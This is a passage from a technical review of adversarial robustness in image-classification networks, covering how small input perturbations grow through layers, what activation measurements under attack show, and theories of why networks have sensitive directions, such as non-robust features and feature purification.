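They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger towards the edges of each class. The network made more mistakes on test digits with larger exponents. When an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started small, rose as the image approached the boundary, and then fell again.

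An exponent measured only at the clean image can understate the danger, because an attack can move the image out of a region where changes hardly grow and into one where they grow quickly.

The ridges may matter less in the wide networks that lead the robustness rankings. In the two-input experiments, the ridges faded as the layers became wider. Storm and colleagues suggest that a very wide network spreads the inputs over many dimensions, so that the last layer can separate the classes. A wide network classified the points fairly well even when they left the hidden weights random and trained only the output layer.

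#### When does high growth mark a boundary?

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, show that the ridge depends on where in the network we measure growth. They consider two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds of equal size. If r is the signed distance from the boundary and α depends on how well separated the clouds are, the ideal classifier gives the second class the probability

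p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αr)).

The slope of p is αp(1 − p), which is largest at the boundary, where p is one half. But a network trained with cross-entropy ideally has the logit αr, whose slope is α everywhere, so the logits have no ridge even though they have the same decision boundary. The ridge appears only when the network converts the logits to probabilities.

If the network is instead trained to output +1 or −1 with a squared-error loss, the ideal output itself has a ridge of growth at the boundary. Storm and colleagues used squared error in their two-input experiments, which may have contributed to the ridges they found. With three classes, the boundary between two of them can be a local minimum of growth near the point where all three meet.

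Growth inside the network may also have no effect on the decision. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden units, tanh(x) and tanh(2(x − 1)), in which the output depends only on the first. At the decision boundary, x = 0, the hidden activations change about 1.01 times as fast as the input. At x = 1 they change 2.04 times as fast, but nearly all of that change is in the second unit, and the first unit's rate has fallen to 0.42. Hidden growth alone would wrongly suggest that the network is most vulnerable near x = 1 rather than at the boundary.

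#### Which layers expand?

In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024) calculated exponents for separate parts of trained networks. They tested ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on one ImageNet photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. Its first pooling layer and four main groups of layers could all enlarge small changes, while its final average-pooling layer shrank them. A small five-layer network trained on a problem with two inputs mostly expanded changes in its first three layers and shrank them later. Expansion was weak or absent in untrained networks, so training seems to produce much of it.

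However, some of the contraction comes from the network's architecture, whatever the network has learned. The last pooling layer of a standard ResNet50 averages each channel over 49 positions, which reduces the ℓ2 length of any change to at most one seventh (1/√49). These exponents also describe the worst direction for each part separately, and a real perturbation may not point in that direction when it reaches that part.

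### ReLUs, normalisation and skip connections

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between the two, a network built from linear layers and ReLUs is linear, and the product of Jacobians gives the change exactly. When a unit switches, the Jacobians can underestimate or overestimate the change. If a unit's input rises from −0.1 to 0.2, the Jacobian predicts no change in the output, but the output rises from 0 to 0.2. If the input falls from 0.1 to −0.2, the Jacobian predicts a fall of 0.3, but the output falls by only 0.1.

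Switching also makes bounds depend on the perturbation budget. When the budget is small, many inactive units are certain to stay inactive, so their weights can be left out of the bound. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, tracked these units and obtained tighter bounds than the global ones, even for large networks such as AlexNet. There are fewer such units when the budget is larger, and the bounds in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) rise with the size of the perturbation until they approach the spectral norm of the full weight matrix.

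Normalisation rescales activations, and so it rescales perturbations too. The usual kind in convolutional networks is batch normalisation, which replaces an activation z with

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β.

When the network classifies images, a batch normalisation layer subtracts a fixed mean μ from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. Both μ and σ are recorded during training. The layer therefore multiplies any change in a channel by γ/σ. If the channel varied little in training, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the layer enlarges a perturbation tenfold. The spectral norm of the preceding weights is a misleading measure of this growth on its own, because doubling those weights also doubles σ and leaves the normalised output unchanged.

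Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes μ and σ from the current input instead. This removes any change that shifts all the activations equally, but it also lets the attacker influence σ.

Skip connections add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Its Jacobian is I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Jacobian of g. For two blocks, the product is

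(I + G_2)(I + G_1) = I + G_1 + G_2 + G_2 G_1.

A residual block adds a function g of its input to the input itself, so a small change passing through two blocks splits into four parts. One part skips both functions, two pass through one function each, and the last passes through both. These parts can reinforce or cancel one another. If each g can multiply a change by at most 0.1, each block multiplies it by between 0.9 and 1.1, and 18 blocks multiply it by between 0.15 and 5.6. Without the skip connections, the same 18 functions in a row would shrink the change to almost nothing. Skip connections therefore help preserve both the details of an image and any perturbation to it. The g in a trained block can multiply a change by more than 0.1, so a real network may multiply it by more than 5.6.

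In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) treat each block as a short time step in a continuous process. In their experiments with two inputs, these networks also had ridges of high growth at the class boundary, and a modified training method could suppress them.

### What the equations leave open

Amplification figures for a single layer are partly arbitrary. If all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer are multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights are divided by ten, the network still gives exactly the same output for every image, so it has the same adversarial examples. But the first layer's amplification is now ten times as high, and the next layer's is a tenth of what it was. A large figure for one layer therefore does not prove that the layer is responsible for the network's vulnerability.

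Comparing adversarial changes with harmless ones avoids this problem, because rescaling a layer affects both equally. Yun and colleagues divide the amplification under attack by a reference value from ordinary image transformations, and find that the excess growth often occurs mainly in a few layers.

Identifying the features involved is harder. A singular value measures how far a layer can stretch a change, but the direction the layer stretches most may mix hundreds of channels. That direction may also differ from one image to the next, as Zou and colleagues found for AlexNet as a whole. Two networks can have the same decision boundary, and so the same adversarial examples, while amplifying perturbations in different layers. Bounds and exponents can therefore give a limit on the growth or summarise it, but finding the layers and channels that carry a perturbation in a trained network requires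 measuring its activations under attack.

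## What do measurements of activations under attack show?

By 2021, adversarial training had led the robustness rankings for several years. But Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* that it was "still not well understood" how small input perturbations accumulate across the intermediate layers until they change the network's prediction, or how adversarial training helps to limit this.

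Researchers can see directly how an attack changes a network's activations by running the network on a clean image and an attacked copy, then comparing the activations layer by layer. Several teams have done this for ordinary networks, adversarially trained ones or both. Some of their conclusions look contradictory because they measured different properties of the activations.

### How the change grows in ordinary networks

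Yun and colleagues made the widest comparison. They tested two ResNets, which have skip connections, and two VGG networks, an older design without them, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each clean image x, they made altered copies x′, some with harmless changes (a random crop, a horizontal flip or random noise) and others using four attacks with a budget of 8/255.

They followed the change through seven or eight steps, each covering one stage of the network. If z_k(x) is the list of activations after stage k and D_k is its length, then

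d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

is the average squared change per activation, and

A_k = d_(k+1) / (d_k + 0.0001)

is its growth over the next step. The small constant avoids division by almost nothing. Because d_k uses squares, an A_k of 100 means that the typical change became ten times as large.

For each step, Yun and colleagues set the limit of normal growth at the average A_k under harmless changes plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its limit in 87.5% of the attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of the harmless ones. For attacked images, the largest A_k averaged 70% of the sum of all the A_k. They call this pattern "a few large shifts".

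| Dataset | Networks | Attacked pairs over a limit | Largest A_k as share of the sum | Usual place of the largest A_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNets | 90–98% | 76–90% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGGs | 96–97% | 63–67% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets | 83–84% | 51–60% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGGs | 82–84% | 78–80% | Fourth to fifth block |
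| ImageNet | ResNets | 85–86% | 71–76% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGGs | 82–84% | 53–78% | Input to first block |

The first result is stronger. It shows that attacks usually cause growth that harmless changes seldom cause. Crops and flips are poor controls because they alter an image far more than an attack does, so random noise is the fairest of the three comparisons.

The 70% figure should be read with care because it is a share of a sum, whereas growth multiplies from step to step. Suppose one step has an A_k of 100 and seven others have an A_k of 2. The large step makes up 88% of the sum, but the seven small steps together multiply the squared change by 128, compared with 100 for the large step. So even in a network with one very large shift, half of the total growth could come from the other steps.

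Where the largest jump occurs may also depend partly on how d_k corrects for layer size. Both ResNets end in 512 features, which feed 10 logits on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. If the squared length of the change stayed the same in this last step, A_k would be about 51, 5 and 0.5 respectively. This could be why the largest jump falls at the logits only on CIFAR-10. Unlike the shares, the limits based on harmless changes allow for this effect.

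Results also varied by attack. At least one step exceeded its limit in 99.9% of images attacked with PGD, but in only 79.8% of those attacked with AutoAttack. Plain PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, so it may push the activations of an undefended network much further than it needs to. About a fifth of the AutoAttack images changed the label without unusual growth at any step. Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as a hypothesis that depends on the setting, not a universal property.

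### Which channels carry the change?

Bai and colleagues looked at individual channels instead of whole layers. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each once normally and once adversarially, and attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD. They compared the 512 channels just before the final linear layer, averaging each channel over all positions in the image.

In the standard networks, attacked images generally produced larger activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mostly by lowering the activations of the attacked images. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller Lipschitz constant in the deeper layers, but they rely on earlier work for this and did not measure the constant themselves.

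They also counted how often each ResNet-18 channel was active for images of a single class, treating a channel as active if its value exceeded a small threshold, such as 1% of the largest value in any channel. In the standard network, clean images activated some channels often and others rarely. Attacked images activated the channels more evenly, with many of the rare ones active more often and some of the common ones suppressed. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but attacked images still activated a group of channels that clean images seldom did, ranked roughly 350th to 500th by frequency.

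With such a low threshold, a channel can count as active while adding almost nothing to any logit. *CIFS* offers a more informative comparison, because it ranks the channels by their effect on the correct class. A ResNet-18 computes the logit of a class as

w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_512 a_512 + b,

where a_k is the average activation of channel k and w_k is its weight for that class. A channel with a positive weight is evidence for the class, and one with a negative weight is evidence against it.

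In a standard ResNet-18, clean images mainly activated channels with positive weights for their own class, while attacks amplified channels with negative weights. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the activations from clean and attacked images matched much better, but attacked images produced much higher activations in about 150 channels near the bottom of the ranking. If each of these channels had a weight of −0.05 and its activation rose by 0.1, the correct class's logit would fall by 0.75, which is enough to change a close decision.

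This finding describes the last step of an attack more than it explains it. Since the last layer is linear, the change in the correct class's logit is the sum over channels of each weight w_k times the change in its activation a_k. An attack that lowers this logit must reduce some channels with positive weights, raise some with negative weights, or both. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so a channel that is zero for clean images can only rise. An attack that spreads its effect over many channels therefore tends to make their use look more even, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

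*CIFS* also compares two classes in the adversarially trained network, which classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly under attack but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels for automobiles were usually those with the largest positive weights, while the most active channels for cats ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. The network therefore relied heavily on features that were only moderately specific to cats, which could make cats easier to attack. But cats also share many features with dogs, which could explain both the ranking and the low accuracy.

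*CIFS* tested the idea by adding a module that scales down the channels with negative weights, and accuracy under 100-step PGD rose by four percentage points. This is an intervention, not just a correlation, but the module also changes how the network trains and which gradients an attacker can use, so the gain doesn't show that over-active channels alone caused the errors.

### Does adversarial training act mainly in the early layers?

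The channel studies concentrate on the end of the network, where the change has already done its growing. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, followed it from the first layer. At each layer they measured the perturbation-to-signal ratio,

PSR = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x + δ)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the clean image. If the pixel values of an image are around 0.5, a perturbation of 8/255 starts with a ratio of about 0.06. At a ratio of 1, the change is as large as the activations themselves. Rescaling a layer doesn't affect this ratio, so it avoids the arbitrariness of single-layer amplification.

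Bakiskan and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. In the standard network, the ratio grew strongly as the perturbation passed through the layers, and adversarial training limited this growth. The difference between the two networks increased quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. This fits the idea that adversarial training stops a perturbation before later layers amplify it, but the ratio alone is not enough to determine which layers are responsible for the better predictions.

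#### Training only part of the network adversarially

For that, Bakiskan and colleagues trained a whole network one way, froze the first layers, reset the remaining ones and trained those the other way. They then measured the cross-entropy loss under 100-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives some of their results for the ResNet, which has 17 convolutional layers in its main path. A dash means the network failed to learn and only guessed.

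| Frozen layers | First part adversarial, rest standard | First part standard, rest adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 1.6 |
| First 5 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| First 9 | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| First 13 | 6.8 | – |
| All 17 | 2.3 | – |

In the middle column, the first few adversarially trained layers reduce the loss most. The first five cut it by almost half, and the next four cut it by only nine more points. The pattern was close to exponential in both the ResNet and a VGG network, and Bakiskan and colleagues conclude from it that the early layers matter most.

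A loss of 19.8 is still far above the 2.3 that a network would get by giving all ten classes the same probability, so the network is extremely confident in wrong answers. Adversarially training the first quarter of the ResNet made it less confident in its mistakes, but Bakiskan and colleagues report no visible gain in robust accuracy.

The right-hand column, however, suggests that later layers with adversarial training can almost entirely make up for a lack of protection in the first five. The loss was 1.78 when those five layers came from standard training and the rest had adversarial training, compared with 1.74 for a control network in which both parts had adversarial training. But once the first 11 layers of the ResNet, or the first four of the VGG network's 13 convolutional layers, came from standard training, the remaining layers learned nothing. Bakiskan and colleagues think that the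 perturbation has by then grown too large for later layers to find any usable pattern.

On this evidence, adversarial training in the first five layers is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for robustness. Robustness seems to depend on the network limiting the perturbation before it has passed through too many layers, and how late this can start differs between designs.

A third experiment supports the emphasis on early layers more directly. Bakiskan and colleagues reset one layer of a robust network and retrained only that layer, using standard training. Robust accuracy fell much further when the layer was an early one than when it was a late one. This is compatible with the previous result because the later layers stayed frozen, so they could not adapt to the larger perturbations reaching them.

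Each of these experiments ran only once, and resetting layers can itself affect the results. Freezing part of a standard network and retraining the rest in the standard way, which should change little, moved the ResNet's loss under attack from 38 to as much as 58. The large trends are probably real, but small differences in the table, such as 1.74 versus 1.78, could be noise.

#### What do the first filters do?

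An early layer could limit a perturbation by cutting it off at a threshold, as a ReLU does at zero. If a unit's input is −0.2 and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1, the output is zero with or without the attack. If the input is +0.2, the whole change passes through. A threshold can therefore remove a perturbation from some parts of an image and leave it unchanged in others.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architectures. The robust models covered 13 architectures and had over 600 million 3-by-3 filters. The ordinary models had varied filters in their first layer, but in almost all the robust ones, many first-layer filters computed a weighted sum of the colour channels at each position. They suggest that the following ReLU then acts as a threshold.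 Activation maps for an attacked photograph of a cat showed that some of these filters had removed the perturbation from the cat, and others from the background.

The sample of models is much larger than in the other studies, but the evidence is correlational. The activation maps show what the filters can do, but not how much robustness would be lost without them. The filters of robust and ordinary models differed strongly in the deepest layers as well as the first. In the deepest layers, ordinary models had many similar, blur-like filters, while robust models had more varied ones.

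Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues give the early layers an even larger role in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 networks with perturbation budgets from zero to 12/255, and recorded the largest absolute weight in each filter. This value was on average much higher in the first two layers than in later layers, and they infer that the first two are mainly responsible for passing perturbations on.

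This inference is weak because the largest change an ℓ∞ attack can make to a unit's output depends on the sum of the unit's absolute weights, not on its largest weight, as the earlier linear example showed. A unit in the first layer of a ResNet-18 has 27 weights, nine for each of three colours, while a unit in a late layer has 4,608. If the weights were all 0.3 in the first layer and all 0.01 in the late layer, the sums would be about 8 and 46, so the late unit would be more sensitive, though batch normalisation then rescales both units' outputs.

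In the same paper, rounding the activations after the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0% on adversarial examples built for the network without rounding. But accuracy fell back to 48.7% when the attacker took the rounding into account.

### Why do early layers sometimes look unaffected?

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary networks. It reports that an attack barely changes activations in the early layers, up to a third of the network.

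Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations for the same group of images. If X and Y hold these activations, with one row per image and the average of each column removed, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the images have the same pattern of similarities and differences in both sets, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common. Here X came from clean images and Y from their attacked copies, at the same layer.

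In an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CKA began close to 1 and fell almost to zero by the last layer. In an adversarially trained one, it stayed high until about the last ten of roughly 80 layers, counting normalisation, activation and pooling as separate layers. Cianfarani and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-50 networks trained on two small subsets of ImageNet.

These results are compatible with a perturbation that grows rapidly from the start, because small changes in the activations barely lower CKA. Suppose an attack adds a change to the centred activations that is one fifth of their size, uncorrelated with them and spread over directions in the same way. CKA is then 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96. A perturbation could therefore grow from 6% to 20% of the size of the activations over the early layers while CKA stayed close to 1. If the change became as large as the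 activations, CKA would fall to 0.5.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which images vary the most. Cianfarani and colleagues cite research showing that deleting parts of the activations that matter for accuracy may not lower CKA much. They argue that this does not affect their use of it, and they got similar results with other similarity measures. Even so, a high value in an early layer shows only that the perturbation hasn't yet disturbed the overall arrangement of the images, which is weak evidence that the layer has resisted the attack.

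#### Deep layers and overfitting

Cianfarani and colleagues also tracked the layers during training. The robust WideResNet-28-10 classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images, an extreme case of robust overfitting. The first two of its three main blocks came close to their final state within about ten epochs and changed little afterwards, while the later layers kept changing. At around epoch 30, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise, and the later layers began to move away from their earlier state.

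The timing suggests that the network memorises attacked training images in its deeper layers. The timing doesn't prove this, because later layers also take longer to settle in standard training. A stronger test would be to freeze the deeper layers at epoch 30 and see whether overfitting stops.

The layers of robust networks were also less specialised. In an ordinary network, the layers form blocks, with high similarity inside a block and low similarity between blocks. In the robust networks, these blocks faded as the training budget grew, and even distant layers had similar activations. Cianfarani and colleagues take this as a sign that the harder task leaves a network of a given size with too little capacity. Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust models have more varied filters. Both findings can be true because the filters within one layer can differ a lot even if successive layers arrange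 the images in much the same way.

### How vulnerable are the hidden layers after adversarial training?

PGD targets the network's final output, and adversarial training normally does the same, so hidden layers may remain easy to disrupt. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, tested this by training small classifiers on the hidden layers of published defences and using them to aim attacks at those layers.

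The new attack, which uses hidden layers, sharply reduced the robust accuracy of some defences. One fell from a reported 77.68% on CIFAR-10 to 0.21%. Adversarial examples that disrupted an early block of such a network often also changed the final label. But AutoAttack, which uses only the output, had already reduced the same defence's accuracy to 1.35%. A strong enough attack could therefore find most of the weakness from the output alone, though using hidden layers was faster.

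Networks trained with mainstream adversarial training held up much better. A TRADES network's accuracy fell from 53.08% under AutoAttack to 52.94% under the hidden-layer attack, and that of a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation fell from 60.04% to 59.94%. Some of this small difference may arise because the new attack used more computation. In a test that isolated the effect of using hidden layers to attack a PGD-trained network, Yu and colleagues measured 41.21% accuracy without them and 41.05% with them.

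They also trained a second network, this time including the hidden-layer classifiers in adversarial training. Accuracy under the full attack rose by 0.2 percentage points to 41.26%, and clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%. We would expect a larger gain in robustness if neglected hidden layers were a major reason for the remaining errors.

In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues averaged each class's training-set activations at every layer of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. The share assigned correctly rose with depth until it roughly matched the network's classification accuracy, which was about 81% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under the attack from *LAFEAT*, the two figures did not converge. Jin and colleagues conclude that standard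 attacks search too narrow a range of perturbations, so adversarial training leaves the intermediate layers under-protected.

As further evidence, they show that PGD always shifts a layer's activations in a direction similar to the gradient of the loss at that layer. But this is largely what one would expect of any successful attack. For a small perturbation, the increase in the loss is approximately the dot product of the gradient at a layer and the change in its activations, so if the loss rises, the dot product has to be positive. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the search is too narrow.

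The mismatch under hidden-layer attacks means that these attacks disturb a network in a way its training did not cover. In the mainstream networks that Yu and colleagues tested, however, this disturbance rarely led to additional wrong labels.

### Steady growth or sudden jumps?

Bakiskan and colleagues found that the perturbation grows over many layers of an ordinary network under attack, while Yun and colleagues found that a few steps account for most of the unusual growth.

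Part of the difference comes from the size of the steps. Yun and colleagues treat a whole residual stage as one step, so gradual growth across the layers in a stage can look like a single jump. For example, the fourth stage of a ResNet-34 contains six convolutional layers. If each layer enlarged the change 1.5 times, the stage would enlarge it about 11 times, and its squared size, which A_k measures, would grow about 130 times.

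Steady growth can't be the whole explanation, though. The third stage of a ResNet-34 has 12 convolutional layers, so equal growth per layer would put the largest jump there. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Yun and colleagues usually found it in the fourth stage, so growth per layer must vary within the network. Averages can also hide jumps. If the perturbation jumps at a different layer in each image, the average over many images will rise smoothly.

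The early-layer and late-layer accounts mostly explain different things. Early layers determine how large the perturbation is when it reaches the rest of the network, and the retraining experiments suggest that later layers cannot repair the damage if the perturbation keeps growing for too long. Late layers determine which class the remaining perturbation favours, so it makes sense that CKA falls there and that *CIFS* finds over-active channels there. Robust overfitting may also happen in these layers. Adversarial training could well reduce the perturbation's growth in the first half of a network while most of the remaining errors still arise in the second half.

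#### Which results are causal?

Most of the evidence compares two networks or two kinds of input. Higher activations, more even channel use, lower CKA and unusual filters all accompany vulnerability, but any of them could be a by-product of it. The remaining experiments changed part of a network and then measured its robustness. Those that retrained a single layer are the easiest to interpret, because everything else stayed fixed. When several layers are retrained, as in the *CIFS* test and most of the experiments by Bakiskan and colleagues, they can adapt to the change, which makes it harder to tell what any one part was doing before.

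A sharper test could be run without changing the weights. One could give a robust network an attacked image, reset the 150 over-active channels to their values for the clean image, and check whether the network now predicts the correct label. Resetting 150 other channels would serve as a control. If resetting the over-active channels restored far more correct labels than the control, that would be good evidence that they carry the attack. Resetting a whole layer would be uninformative in a network without skip connections, because the output would always return to its clean value.

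A test that mixes clean and attacked channels may put the network in a state that no image could produce. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026), a study that adds random noise directly to hidden activations, explains that a change to the input can reach only a limited part of the space of possible activations, because it has to pass through the earlier layers first. The network's response to the mixture may therefore be weak evidence about real attacks.

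#### How far do the results carry over?

Nearly all of these experiments used small images and modest networks. Bai and colleagues, *CIFS*, Bakiskan and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues used networks about the size of a ResNet-18, which has some 11 million parameters, and mostly CIFAR-10 images. The *CIFS* network had a robust accuracy of 46.6%. The best networks on RobustBench are much deeper and more robust, and may well limit perturbations differently. Cianfarani and colleagues found that the activations for clean and attacked images differed more in larger robust networks.

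The results also depend on the dataset. Gavrikov and Keuper measured the overall difference between the filters of robust and ordinary models, where zero means no difference, and found 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 for ImageNet. They suspect the ImageNet figure is low partly because those models were smaller and less robust. They also had to leave out the first layer of the ImageNet models because its filters are larger than 3 by 3. Yun and colleagues found that the largest jump in both VGG networks usually occurred in the last layer on CIFAR-10 but in the first block on ImageNet.

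## Why do networks have such sensitive directions at all?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account explains how an attacker adds up many small changes along a sensitive direction, but not why training leaves a network with such directions. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training images, gradient descent, the way networks store information, the geometry of image space and the network's architecture.

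### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that networks are sensitive in these directions because the directions help them classify. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network picks up any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns invisible to people. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

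E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and it is robust if it still does so under the worst perturbation within the budget,

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but not after an attacker perturbs them. For instance, the average of the 10,000 weak features in the earlier accuracy trade-off example predicts the label almost perfectly until an attacker shifts every feature by 0.1.

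The main evidence is an experiment with images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the correct label with the new one. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

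The new class is random in one version and always the next class in a fixed order in the other. In the second version, every dog is labelled a frog, so a network that relied on what people see would get nearly every test image wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, and its last two rows come from a variant described below.

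| Training images | 2019 result | 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| New class next in order | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Random, perturbations that fool only one network | – | 11.3% |
| Next in order, perturbations that fool only one network | – | 7.8% |

The second network could learn to classify ordinary photographs only because the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in those photographs. Perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features. These may explain a little of the network's accuracy in the random version, but they can't explain its accuracy in the other version, where the visible content of each image points to the wrong class.

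The account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar images should learn similar non-robust features. Of five architectures trained on the relabelled images, those that learned most were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

On this view, adversarial training works by making non-robust features useless. The attack reverses their correlation with the label during training, so the network stops relying on them and loses some of the clean accuracy they had provided. To test this, the 2019 team built a training set meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each original training image, they took an unrelated image, changed it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original, and gave it the original's label. Standard training on these images produced some robustness, but almost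 none when an ordinary network was used to make them.

#### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Preetum Nakkiran soon built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack fools one network but keeps several others, trained the same way from different random starts, predicting the correct class. Crawford and colleagues, who call these examples adversarial bugs, confirmed that a network trained on them learns almost nothing (last two rows of the table). Bugs are also fragile. A random crop, rotation or colour change restored the original label about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

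To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues ran clean and attacked images through four other networks of the same design. They counted an example as a bug if the four networks' outputs changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between two classes. By this measure, bugs made up 39.6% of successful PGD attacks on a standard ResNet-50 at 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they made up 36.6% at 8/255. Altering the shared features took an average perturbation of about 3/255 in the standard network and 13/255 in the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training made the features themselves more robust.

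These shares cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. The four networks also have the same design, so they might share a flaw unrelated to the images. Still, another result suggests that the two weaknesses are separate. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2% but did not change the perturbation needed to alter the features.

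#### Is the weakness in the data?

The results for the filtered training set have held up less well than those for the relabelled one. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the filtered set and found that standard training on it gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found little robustness under AutoAttack, and concluded that the data cannot be the only source of the problem.

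Over 90% of the successful attacks at a perturbation size of 8/255 altered shared features, so bugs probably do not explain most of them. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network learned new non-robust features from images chosen to exclude such features. If so, filtering the data cannot replace adversarial training, because the features a network learns do not depend on the images alone.

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features should count as features. They trained networks on filtered images with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the least favourable method on CIFAR-10, images containing robust features gave 79% of the accuracy from ordinary images, while those containing non-robust features gave 31%. They regard non-robust features as shortcuts that work mainly for supervised classification.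 This is a good reason not to treat them as general knowledge about images, but the networks attacked in these experiments are supervised classifiers, so the shortcuts can still explain why they fail.

### What gradient descent leaves behind

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace the problem to the way gradient descent builds features. They study artificial images, each of which is a sum of a few patterns plus noise:

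x = M z + noise

The columns of M are d orthogonal patterns, and z lists how strongly each is present. Only about k of z's d entries are nonzero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of z's entries, in which every pattern counts about equally. The network has one hidden layer of slightly smoothed ReLU units in mirrored pairs, with fixed output weights and thresholds that rise on a set schedule.

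For this model they prove that standard training gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Leaving out constants and signs, many hidden units end up with the weights

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · (sum of all the other patterns).

One part of a neuron's weights detects a single pattern. The rest is a faint trace of every other pattern, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because each training step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns always correlates with it slightly. Training on clean images doesn't remove the mixture, because each image contains too few patterns for it to respond noticeably.

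Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, and each image contains 64 of them at a strength of 1/8, which gives the image a length of 1. With one unit per pattern, the network's output is typically about 1 in size. The mixture's weights are 64/10,000 = 0.0064, and on a clean image the mixture changes a unit's input by only about 0.0064. An attacker now spreads a perturbation of length 0.025 evenly over all 10,000 patterns, changing each by 0.00025. In every unit the mixture adds up these changes to

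10,000 × 0.00025 × 0.0064 = 0.016.

Over the 64 active units this adds up to about 1, enough to reverse a typical output. Without the mixtures, the attacker does best by concentrating on the 64 patterns present, which requires a perturbation of length 0.125, five times as long.

Adversarial training removes the mixtures, because attacked images do make them respond. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their model this changes the weights only slightly. The network cleans up its existing features, whereas it would drop old features or learn new ones if adversarial training worked by discarding non-robust features. They report the same pattern in AlexNet and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where most units' weights kept pointing in a similar direction while the ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%. However, they began adversarial training from the standard network's weights, which makes a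 small change more likely.

The theory also explains why one perturbation can fool independently trained networks, an effect called transfer. The mixtures depend on the data and on gradient descent but not on the random starting weights.

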